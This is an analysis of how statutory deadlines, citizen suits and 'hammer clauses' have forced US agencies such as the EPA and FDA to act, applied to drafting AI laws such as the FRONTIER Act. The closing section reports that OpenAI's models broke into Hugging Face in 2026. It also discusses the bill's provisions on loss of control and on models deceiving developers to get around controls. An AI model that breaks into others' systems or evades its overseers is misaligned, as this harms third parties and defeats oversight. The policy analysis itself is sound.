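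The D.C. Circuit and the Eighth Circuit still weigh the *TRAC* factors. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit refused to help Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, although the FDA admitted it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for reviewing applications. The agency was late with everyone's applications, and the judges saw no benefit in moving Barr to the front of the line and everyone else back.

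Both positions have some support in the text. Sylvester argues that action is "unlawfully withheld" once a deadline passes, and that courts should consider reasonableness only when there is no deadline. Courts in the D.C. Circuit rely on another section of the same Act, which preserves judges' power to deny relief on equitable grounds (fairness and practicality). Sylvester's reading better explains why Congress used two phrases, but the D.C. Circuit's approach matters more in practice because many statutes send challenges to that court.

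A legislature could settle the question for its own AI law:

> If the Secretary has not made a decision by the deadline, the court shall order the Secretary to make it within 30 days. The court may not excuse the delay because of the Secretary's other work or the need for further study.

Under *Norton*, the Secretary would still choose what to decide, and could obey the order by deciding that the model was safe. The plaintiffs would then need a second lawsuit to challenge the reasons for that decision.

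### Citizen suits

Many environmental laws have their own citizen-suit provision, which lets private persons sue to make an agency perform a mandatory duty. The plaintiff usually has to give the agency 60 days' notice before suing. The court may make the government pay the plaintiff's legal costs, which encourages groups to sue over delays that harm no single person enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The Constitution still limits who may bring a case.

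A right to sue is only as strong as the duty it enforces, as *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Reilly* (1991) shows. In that case, Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal district court in Washington considered the NRDC's suit against the EPA over two water pollution duties.

The first duty came from a 1987 law. It required the EPA to identify industries that discharged toxic pollutants but had no national limits on them, and to issue limits for the first group by February 1991. The EPA argued that this was only a "target date" and that it needed more time to do the science properly. Lamberth rejected the argument because deadlines would mean nothing if they applied only when an agency happened to meet them.

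The EPA had also identified only some of the industries, so the rest would never have had a deadline. Lamberth ruled that the agency could not control its own workload by leaving out polluters it knew about. An AI regulator might try the same thing if its deadline started only when it put a model on a list.

The second claim concerned a 1984 law that gave the EPA 18 months after a study to issue the rules "necessary" to control hazardous waste in sewage. The EPA had issued some rules, and Lamberth rejected the claim, holding that the law left the choice of rules to the agency and that the NRDC could not use a citizen suit to demand stricter ones. A clause telling an AI regulator to issue "such rules as are necessary to secure frontier models" would have the same weakness, so the statute should list what the rules must cover.

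### When the agency says the subject is too complex

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste facilities. The agency missed the deadline in April 1978, and Illinois and several environmental groups sued. At first, Judge Gerhard Gesell repeatedly gave the agency more time. In January 1979 he set a new deadline of December, and in December he extended that to the fall of 1980. In 1981 he asked only for a progress report by September, then allowed another month for that.

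In the report, Anne Gorsuch's EPA asked for two more years to write rules for existing landfills and other land disposal sites. It said these sites raised very complex technical and policy issues that the research done under the previous Administrator could not resolve.

In *State of Illinois v. Gorsuch* (1981), Judge Gesell refused to give the EPA more time. He reasoned that Congress had allowed only 18 months because it did not expect the agency to "resolve every conceivable problem before issuing regulations". The EPA could issue rules now and revise them as it learned more. He ordered it to issue them by February 1, 1982, and ruled out any further extension.

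Gesell treated the deadline as Congress's decision about how much knowledge was enough, without denying that the subject was complex or that the EPA had more to learn. An AI statute would write that reasoning into law if it required a decision based on the best evaluations available at the deadline.

But Gesell took three years to lose patience, and the EPA did not issue the rules until July 1982, more than four years after Congress's deadline. In that time, developers might release several generations of AI models. An AI statute could allow one extension of fixed length, and only if the regulator names the test it is waiting for and the date it expects the result.

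### Delay from the White House

Another part of the government may also stop an agency that is ready to act. In November 1984, Congress gave the EPA less than four months to issue final standards for underground hazardous waste tanks that nobody could enter to inspect. On March 4, 1985, three days after the deadline, OMB was only beginning to review proposed standards.

The EPA expected OMB's review of its proposal to take 10 days. But OMB wanted more information, and it disagreed with the EPA's plan to contain all leaks. It wanted to prevent only those that a risk analysis showed to threaten health. OMB cleared the proposal on June 12, two weeks after the Environmental Defense Fund sued.

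The lawsuit showed that OMB often delayed EPA rules that had statutory or court deadlines. The EPA had sent OMB 169 such rules, and OMB had extended its review 86 times, with an average delay of 91 days. President Reagan's executive order on regulatory review exempted rules when a review would conflict with such deadlines, but OMB had apparently ignored the exemption.

In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), Judge Thomas Flannery ordered the EPA to issue the final standards by June 30. He also declared that OMB could not use its review to delay rules under the 1984 law past their deadlines. He declined to bar OMB from discussing the rules with the EPA, because the president may supervise agencies.

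White House review is usually a small part of the total delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that for the costliest rules it took 3% to 9% of the total time. That is an average, so a controversial rule could still face a long delay, and an order restricting a leading American AI model would certainly be controversial. The statute could require the regulator to act by the deadline whether or not any other office has finished its review.

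### The cost of haste

An agency that rushes to meet a deadline may skip steps that improve its decisions. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines more often use interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. Courts sometimes allow this when the deadline is very tight and the statute is complicated. Outside researchers might use the comment period for an AI rule to point out that a required test doesn't work. Deadlines also draw staff away from work without deadlines, even if that work is more important.

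The best-known evidence that haste does harm comes from drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, although no law required the FDA to meet the deadlines.

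Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues studied the approval times of all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came "right up against the deadline". Drugs approved that close to the deadline were reportedly two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and two to seven times as likely to get a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label (*FDA deadlines compromise drug safety*, Outsourcing-Pharma, 2008).

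The FDA challenged the findings with its own statistics, CTV News reported in *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. It also found mistakes in the study. Carpenter admitted the mistakes and revised his numbers, but said the FDA's records also contained errors and his conclusion still held. The revised numbers gave the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller study in 2012.

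The pattern doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the harm. Reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the end, in which case the drugs approved late would have had more problems on any schedule. But the bunching suggests that the deadlines affected when reviewers approved drugs, and a few more weeks of study would matter most for the doubtful ones.

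An AI regulator that had to restrict a model or declare it harmless within 90 days would face a similar temptation as the deadline approached. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to restrict the model temporarily if it is in doubt, and by setting a second deadline for the final decision.

Wu proposes rewarding agencies for issuing rules on time instead of penalizing them for delay. Courts would review a timely rule less strictly or on fewer grounds. This would help an agency that is slow because it is short of staff and afraid of losing in court. It could also protect a hasty and badly reasoned rule. Wu concedes that the reward may never be appropriate when the agency and Congress want very different things, because an agency that opposes the law could issue a weak rule on time and face less scrutiny for it.

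## How do hammer clauses work, and what have they achieved?

A hammer clause imposes a default rule chosen by the legislature if an agency misses its deadline, so companies that would normally gain from delay may want the agency to finish on time. The best evidence comes from the 1984 hazardous waste law. The EPA met the deadlines Congress had backed with a ban. It left some wastes out when the default was milder, and it was years late with a duty that had no default. Hammer clauses are weaker when the agency writes the default or when companies expect Congress to cancel it.

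### Who gains from delay

Any law that tells an agency to write a rule also sets a default for what happens until the agency acts, even if the drafter never considered it. Usually, companies carry on as before. Opponents of the rule then only have to slow the agency down, for example by requesting more studies, and the delay saves companies money.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a security rule would cost an AI developer $100 million a year. If no rule applies until the regulator acts, the developer saves $100 million for each year of delay. A hammer clause changes this incentive by setting a default that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline. If the default is a ban that would cost the developer $1 billion a year, each year of delay leaves it $900 million worse off than the rule would, so it has reason to press the regulator to finish the rule. If the default is a set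 of conditions that cost $60 million a year, the developer still saves $40 million a year by waiting.

Congress has used at least five kinds of default:

| Kind | What happens at the deadline | Example | Who then wants the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hammer | The activity becomes illegal | Land disposal of hazardous waste, 1984 | Companies that depend on the activity |
| Soft hammer | The activity may continue under interim conditions | Some hazardous wastes, 1984 | Companies that would find the rule cheaper than the conditions |
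| Proposed rules become final | The agency's own draft becomes binding | Food labels, 1990 | Anyone who dislikes the draft |
| Case-by-case permits | Each plant must apply for its own limits | Toxic air pollutants, 1990 | The plants, and the states that issue the permits |
| Budget cut | The agency's offices lose part of their money | A statute that withheld a percentage of certain offices' budgets until the agency issued a final rule | The agency's managers |

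Cutting the agency's budget, which the Congressional Research Service mentions in its survey of timing tools, is probably the weakest hammer against a reluctant regulator. It costs companies nothing and takes money from the people who may have to write the rule. An agency head who opposes the program might not mind losing the money.

### Hazardous waste: the 1984 schedule

By 1984 Congress had waited years for the EPA's overdue hazardous waste rules, and a scandal over favoritism in the waste program had driven out the agency's leaders. Mugdan and Adler, who both worked for the EPA as lawyers, concluded in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* that Congress no longer trusted the agency to turn broad aims into rules and so acted "as its own regulatory agency".

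In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress set out to end the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste, one group of wastes at a time. Land disposal included landfills, waste ponds and injection wells. A company could still use these methods if it first treated the waste to a standard set by the EPA, or if it showed "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous would escape from the site for as long as the waste remained hazardous. In an article also titled *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Rosbe and Gulley (1984), two lawyers in private practice, considered that second test nearly impossible to pass.

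In practice, most companies needed the EPA to set a treatment standard. If the EPA had not set one before a ban took effect, they could not put the waste in a landfill, even if they had treated it well.

Congress itself named two groups of especially worrying wastes. It told the EPA to rank the rest by hazard and volume and divide them into thirds, with the most dangerous high-volume wastes first.

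| Wastes | Deadline | Default | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Ban | Published its rule the day before |
| The "California list": for example, strong acids and liquids high in cyanide, heavy metals or PCBs | July 8, 1987 | Ban | Published its rule that day |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | Interim conditions | Its rule took effect that day but left some wastes out |
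| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Interim conditions | Its rule took effect that day but left some wastes out |
| Everything left | May 8, 1990 | Ban | Issued its rule that day |

The interim conditions were the soft hammer. A company could go on using a landfill or pond if the site met the requirements for new ones, which included two liners, groundwater monitoring and a system to collect leaks. The company also had to certify that it had looked for a way to treat the waste and that the landfill or pond was the only practical alternative.

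Congress also let the EPA postpone a ban on a particular waste for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat it. A company with a binding contract to build or obtain that capacity could get one more year, which the EPA could renew once. In the meantime, the waste could go only to landfills and ponds that met the stricter requirements.

### What the EPA delivered

Rosbe and Gulley doubted that the EPA could meet the schedule, but they predicted that companies would press the agency to act in time because the law had made delay a problem for the companies too.

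The agency kept to the schedule almost to the day. The dates in the table come from a list of federal waste rules in J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope*, except the last, which comes from an EPA press release (1990) announcing that the program was complete. In *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), another EPA lawyer called the hammers "indeed effective" and wrote that the agency had issued all its treatment rules on time.

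Hill is right about the dates, but the EPA's first two rules each left out some wastes. The 1989 rule for the second third set standards for certain "soft hammer" wastes from the first third that the EPA had not covered the year before, but it omitted some wastes from the second third. The EPA set standards for the remaining wastes in May 1990, when the alternative was a ban. It had also moved several awkward wastes into the last group, including those that were both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

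Congress had given the EPA a similar duty for any waste it identified as hazardous after the law passed. The agency had six months to decide whether to ban land disposal of the waste, but the law set no automatic consequence for missing the deadline. In October 1986, for example, it listed wastes from making a group of fungicides, so a decision was due in 1987. The Environmental Defense Fund sued in 1989, and under a proposed settlement the EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris* (1992) set standards for a batch of newly listed wastes.

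This comparison is about as close to an experiment as the history of hammer clauses offers, because the agency, the statute and the kind of work were the same. The EPA was more punctual when the default was stricter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because six months was a very short time and the agency may have neglected the new wastes to work on those covered by a hammer clause.

The same law contained a hammer for small businesses such as dry cleaners and gas stations. The EPA had exempted most of these businesses from its waste rules, and Congress ordered the agency to write standards for over 130,000 of them by March 31, 1986. If the EPA missed the deadline, the businesses would have to send their waste to regulated sites, document each shipment and keep the records for three years. The EPA published its rule a week early.

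### Food labels: when the agency's draft becomes law

In November 1990, Congress ordered the FDA to overhaul food labels. The agency had a year to propose rules and another year to finish them. If it missed the second deadline, its proposed rules would become final.

The FDA had no final rules by the deadline of November 8, 1992, five days after a presidential election, so the proposed rules became final that day. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat labels, had been disputing the label's design with the FDA. On December 2, HHS, the FDA's parent department, announced an agreement on the label in *Labeling for Processed Foods* (1992).

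The FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), published on January 6, revoked the default rules that had become final and replaced them with new ones, which drew on more than 40,000 comments. The default had been law for 59 days, but no company had yet been required to change a label because of it. The FDA blamed the delay on "circumstances outside FDA's control" and said that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by forcing everyone to settle their arguments.

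An agency that has just missed a deadline has an obvious reason to call the result a success, but *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill 1995), a case study of the label rules, also found that the hammer had an important effect. The hammer pushed the FDA to settle the main issues. It also strengthened the agency against food companies and opponents elsewhere in the executive branch, because if they blocked the final rules, they would get the FDA's draft instead.

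The FDA wanted to reform food labels, however, and this kind of hammer suits an agency that wants to act but faces opposition. An agency that doesn't want to regulate can propose a weak rule and let it become final, or propose nothing, which leaves no draft to become final.

The default took effect again in 1993, for rules on packages with misleading empty space. The proposal became final on May 10, and the FDA revoked it the following January, according to its *Misleading Containers; Nonfunctional Slack-Fill* (1994). In both cases the default ended when the agency issued a better-considered rule, which is how such a clause should work. But the FDA revoked the label rules without first asking for public comment, and a less willing agency might try the same shortcut to replace a strong default with a weak rule.

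### Toxic air pollutants: a permit for each plant

In 1990, Congress revived the stalled toxic air pollution program with its own list of 189 pollutants. It also told the EPA to base its first standards on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, so the agency no longer had to work out a safe dose first.

The EPA had to cover the industries in batches by November 2000. If it was 18 months late with an industry, the default required each large plant in that industry to apply for its own permit, and the state to set limits as strict as the ones it thought the EPA would have chosen. This would have been slow and expensive for everybody. Companies would have faced different limits in different states, and state officials would have had to repeat the EPA's analysis plant by plant.

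The EPA missed the last deadline for dozens of industries, so the applications were due in May 2002. Shortly before then, the agency split the application in two. The part due in May was little more than a notice that the plant existed, and companies would get two more years to submit the rest. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued and won a faster timetable. The EPA finished most of the missing standards by 2004, before many plants needed their own permits.

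The default therefore took legal effect but had little practical effect, which shows that an agency may be able to weaken a hammer clause if it also writes the procedure for applying it. The default was still useful as a backstop. After the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's standards for industrial boilers in 2007, North Carolina used the permit process to set its own limits.

The program as a whole did far better than its predecessor. By 2004 the EPA had issued nearly 100 standards covering 174 kinds of industrial source, compared with standards for seven pollutants before 1990. The list and the simpler test probably explain most of the improvement, since the EPA issued many of the standards late despite the hammer.

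### What makes a default credible

A default influences companies only if they expect it to take effect. Sylvester notes that the default must be unpleasant enough to make the agency act, but not so unpleasant that Congress would oppose letting it take effect.

A milder default can put more pressure on a company than a harsh one if Congress is more likely to let it stand. For example, a developer might face a rule that would cost it $100 million. If the default is a ban that would cost $1 billion, but the developer sees only a 5% chance that Congress will let it stand, the expected cost is $50 million, and the developer is better off waiting. If the default would cost $300 million and has an 80% chance of surviving, the expected cost is $240 million, so the developer should want the rule.

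Many defaults in American law have proved too harsh. Congress blocked the saccharin ban, for example. A 2005 law required airport security and other federal agencies, starting in May 2008, to refuse driver's licenses that did not meet new standards. That would have stranded millions of travelers, and Sylvester reports that the government kept postponing the date, eventually to May 2025. The president may also decline to enforce a default, as happened with the deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app.

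The food label law met the same kind of resistance from makers of vitamins and other dietary supplements. In October 1992, a month before the hammer was due to take effect, Congress suspended the law for supplements until December 1993 (FDA, 1994). Congress gave the FDA a new deadline of December 31 and again provided that the agency's proposal would become final if it missed the deadline. The Tan Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that the FDA "fully intends" to meet it.

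By then the manufacturers were lobbying Congress instead. They argued that regulators meant to take away products that an estimated 60 million Americans used every day, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that letters and calls had deluged Capitol Hill. The FDA published its final rules in the first days of 1994. That October, Congress passed a law that gave supplement makers much more freedom. Even when a hammer makes an agency finish a rule, the industry can still ask the legislature for a different law.

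Congress left the hazardous waste bans in place despite their severity, partly because companies could comply by treating their waste once the EPA had set a standard, and the law gave them extra time if the treatment plants did not exist. Congress had also used the soft hammer for the first third, which contained the dangerous wastes that industry produced in the largest volumes, where an outright ban would have been the hardest to sustain.

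Companies could also see that Congress was willing to impose heavy costs. Another part of the 1984 law required owners of most existing waste ponds to install liners and leak collection within four years, without waiting for an EPA rule. Hill reports that this forced more than 90% of the ponds to close. As the last ban approached in 1990, few waste producers could have assumed that Congress would spare them.

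### Objections

The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective at making agencies act faster, but it cites a case study in which the agency neglected its other duties and left decisions to junior staff. The newly listed wastes may be another example of such neglect. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Waste Curbs Faulted* reports that the General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, studied the same period and found that the EPA had made only limited progress in identifying hazardous wastes. The EPA blamed a lack of resources and "competing priorities".

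That study covered a decade in which the EPA mostly worked without hammers, so they can't be the main cause. Congress may also have been right to put the most dangerous wastes first. The objection still has force, because each additional hammer makes the others less useful. If every duty in an AI law had one, the regulator would again have to choose which deadlines to miss. A legislature should save hammers for the two or three duties that matter most and fund the staff to carry them out.

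The same case study found that the agency arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific issues. The EPA avoided part of this problem with hazardous waste by basing its standards on the best demonstrated treatment technology, because it could not determine what level of each chemical would be safe in a landfill. Hill reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld this approach in 1989 but told the agency to explain it better. The EPA replied that the risks of land disposal were too uncertain to support a precise limit.

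An AI regulator could similarly find out which safeguards the most careful developers already use and require the others to match them, even if it didn't know how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This works only while at least one developer has good safeguards.

A reluctant agency could also issue a weak rule just to keep the hammer from taking effect. The 1984 law partly guarded against this by requiring treatment that would "substantially diminish the toxicity of the waste" or make it much less likely to spread, which gave judges a standard to enforce. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of the EPA's last rule because it let companies dilute some wastes without dealing with the toxic chemicals in them. A hammer clause without a minimum standard for the agency's rule mostly guarantees that there will be some rule.

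Sylvester would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines strictly. She accepts that hammers save the time and cost of a lawsuit, but worries that they could lock in bad policy when an agency is late through no fault of its own. A default requires Congress to write a technical rule without an agency's expertise, and members of Congress may be unable to agree on the details.

Some evidence supports her view. Mugdan and Adler found that Congress, thinking the EPA had been too lax, wrote detailed new provisions for small waste producers that accidentally let some of them store waste for longer than before. *Environmental legislation in the ninety-ninth Congress*, published in the magazine *Resources*, discusses later laws in which Congress again acted as a direct regulator and calls the evidence on the changes mixed.

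But court enforcement was also slow for the newly listed wastes, whose standards took until 1992 despite a firm deadline and a determined plaintiff. A court order leaves the decision to the agency, whereas a hammer clause writes the default into the statute. Sylvester's proposal also requires the D.C. Circuit to stop weighing an agency's excuses, either by its own choice or because Congress tells it to. For frontier models, which developers replace quickly, a hammer looks better as long as the default is simple enough for legislators to understand and easy to replace. Legislators could also add a right to sue.

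### Three defaults for an AI law

The simplest AI default would be a ban:

> If the Secretary has not issued final security rules by January 1, 2028, no developer may release a new frontier model until the Secretary issues them.

The ban would put pressure on developers with a model nearly ready for release, who would in turn press the Secretary. But a company whose best model was already on sale might welcome a freeze on its rivals' releases. The threat of a ban would also be hard to believe, because every developer affected would tell Congress that the ban would hand the market to China, and Congress might well postpone the date. An exception for developers that adopt a short list of safeguards would make the ban easier to sustain.

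A legislature that trusts its regulator more than the regulator's opponents could copy the food label law:

> If the Secretary has not issued final security rules by January 1, 2028, the Secretary's proposed rules become final. If the Secretary has proposed none, developers shall follow the safeguards listed in this Act.

Here the pressure would fall on companies that dislike the draft and on White House officials holding up the final version. The second sentence addresses a Secretary who would rather not propose anything. It does not prevent the Secretary from proposing weak rules, so the law should also require any proposal to be at least as strict as the listed safeguards.

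The third default would apply to one model at a time:

> If an independent evaluator reports that it cannot rule out that a frontier model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the Secretary has 60 days to decide whether to restrict the model. If the Secretary has not decided by then, the developer may offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and only with the safeguards listed in this Act, until the Secretary decides.

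This would put pressure on the developer of that model, the company best placed to supply the missing evidence. The developer would lose customers while its competitors carried on, so it would have a strong reason to pay for better tests and hand over the results. Congress would also be less likely to step in for one company than for a whole industry. But the Secretary might leave the interim conditions in place indefinitely, especially if the developer found them bearable. The 1984 law addressed this problem by following its interim conditions with a ban. An AI law could likewise suspend all access to the model if the Secretary still had not decided after six months.

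## What do American AI laws and bills oblige regulators to do?

American AI laws and bills mostly oblige regulators to write rules and to collect and read reports. None of the main ones obliges an official to restrict a dangerous model, however strong the evidence. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but the Secretary could always decline, and the deadlines on that power mostly protect the developer. California and New York have enacted laws that rely on disclosure. The federal measures were all still bills, drafts or outlines when last reported in autumn 2026.

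### Rules and licenses in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which LawAI, a legal research group, says the two negotiated intensely for months. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

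The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large" one must also have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The bill assigns most of the government's duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 3 gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. One sets minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, another covers the licensing of independent evaluators, and the third defines which changes to a model or framework are significant. Agencies miss most such deadlines. A court could order the Under Secretary to issue overdue rules, but the bill contains no default that applies if they are late. It also provides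 no funding, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

Late rules on frameworks would do limited damage, because section 4 lists what a framework must contain and large developers must have one within a year of enactment anyway. A bigger problem may be that section 4 doesn't require frameworks to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office states that they must. Section 4's penalties cover only violations of "this section", so a developer could argue that it can ignore the section 3 rules without being fined, though one added sentence would settle the point.

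Late licensing would do much more damage, because it would delay the requirement that very large developers hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under section 5(b), that requirement takes effect one year after the Under Secretary "first licenses" an evaluator with capacity for a client, and the bill sets no date for that first license.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Nobody can be sure of that with today's tests. An Under Secretary could therefore reject every applicant in good faith, and developers' duty to hire an evaluator would never start. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the first license followed a year later, developers would have until January 1, 2029, to hire an evaluator,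 and the first report could arrive six months after that.

A fixed date would solve most of this:

> A very large frontier developer shall retain a licensed evaluator by January 1, 2028. If the Under Secretary has licensed none by then, the developer shall retain an evaluator that meets the independence requirements for auditors in section 4.

The standard for evaluators is also loose. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass. If the chance were 3%, it would fail. No current test can distinguish 1% from 3%, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions. A model could also pass without a cheap safeguard that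 would have halved the risk.

One part of the licensing section does work like a trigger. The Under Secretary's rules must list findings that "require" the official to revoke an evaluator's license, such as that the evaluator has lost its independence or that new technology has made its methods obsolete. But the official decides whether to make the finding and has no deadline.

### Thresholds that only go up

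Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary change the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but only by raising them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the answer.

This conflicts with the bill's criterion for the thresholds. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. If a better algorithm let a developer build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the criterion would require a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set one, and Congress would have to amend the law.

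The sponsors understandably want to reassure small developers that no official will later extend the law to them, and a threshold that can only rise does that. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor who praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies. A drafter could keep most of that reassurance by allowing the computing threshold to fall while leaving the revenue and spending thresholds alone.

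### Duties that start without the agency

Several of the developers' duties do not depend on the Under Secretary, which is probably the bill's best protection against a reluctant regulator.

| Developer's duty | Who has it | When it starts | Must the agency act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers | On enactment | No |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | All frontier developers | On enactment | No |
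| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | After one year | No |
| Hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework | Large developers | After one year | No |
| Register, and pay a fee | Large developers | After one year | Yes: set the form and the fee |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When a reporting channel exists | Yes: create the channel, due in 180 days |
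| Hire a licensed evaluator | Very large developers | One year after the first license | Yes: grant a license |

The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework can get a perfect audit. Only the licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework is good enough, and an agency could keep that duty from starting by doing nothing.

The registration rule appears to contain an accidental hammer clause. From one year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement in the form the Under Secretary prescribes. If the Under Secretary never prescribed a form, every large developer would arguably be breaking the law. A court would probably excuse a company that had tried to register, and the fine is only $10,000 a day. Still, companies would have a reason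 to press for the form, and the drafters could have created the same pressure for more important rules.

### The power to suspend a model

Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending".

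This wording requires less proof than it seems to. The risk must be present, but the harm can come later, so a Secretary could reasonably treat a model that would help someone make a biological weapon today as a present risk. Scientific uncertainty would not stop a Secretary who wanted to act.

The bill would not force a reluctant Secretary to act either. Under section 5(p), if an evaluator decides that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours "for consideration of an emergency order". The bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer the referral, give reasons or decide by any date. Because the power is discretionary, a court would almost certainly refuse to review the Secretary's inaction.

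Section 8 makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Once the Secretary issues an order, however, the duties and deadlines multiply:

- The Secretary "shall" rescind the order if the risk has passed or the developer has met the conditions in it.
- The Secretary must grant or deny a developer's application for rescission within 14 days.
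- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lapses after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding.
- If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

These limits are individually reasonable, since an order could cost a company billions of dollars, but together they could leave the Secretary unable to act. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1 and the developer asks for a hearing on March 11, the last permitted day. The Secretary must decide by April 10 and issue any final order by April 15, when the provisional order lapses. The bill allows a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and it forbids a second provisional order based on the same facts. A Secretary who ran a week late could therefore lose the power to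 restrict the model until the facts changed.

This is a hammer clause that works in the developer's favor, since the model returns to use automatically if the official does nothing. Congress could keep the protection and remove the trap by extending the provisional order until the Secretary has decided the hearing, and could add a matching duty at the start:

> Within 7 days after receiving a referral, the Secretary shall either issue a provisional order or publish a finding, with reasons, that the model does not present an imminent catastrophic risk.

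### The bill and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI followed five days later. If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in effect, with its rules issued, its reporting channel open and a licensed evaluator at work, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, but the Act would have required little action from anyone in response.

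The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which requires far more damage than anyone has reported here. The third, "loss of control" of a model, fits the break-in best, but the bill doesn't define it, and OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled models it was able to switch off. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of the fourth, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

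If OpenAI accepted that it had lost control, the bill would have worked like this:

| Who | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident occurred | Tell Hugging Face or the public, or pause training |
| Under Secretary | "Review" the report | Investigate, reply, or order a new outside assessment |
| Licensed evaluator | Report within 7 days if it decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, and refer the matter within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Reach either conclusion |
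| Secretary of Commerce | Nothing | Consider or issue an emergency order |
| State attorneys general | Nothing | Sign up to receive the reports, or sue over violations |

The 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned enough to believe that an incident had occurred. The bill doesn't require developers to monitor their models closely enough to detect one, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps at the time. The confidential report would have had to give the date, the reason the incident was critical and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could have required further details by rule. Congress and the president would have received anonymized totals, starting in January 2028.

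The Under Secretary's duty to "review" the report resembles the Interior Department's duty to review its environmental procedures, which a court held did not require the department to finish the review. The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra outside assessment, which the bill specifically allows after a critical safety incident. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand documents or question employees.

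OpenAI's strongest obligation would have come from its own published framework. A large developer must comply with its framework or face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the framework must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to stop training after an escape, the law would have required it to do so, but a commitment to "take appropriate steps" would have required little more than that. A company can also change its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days later.

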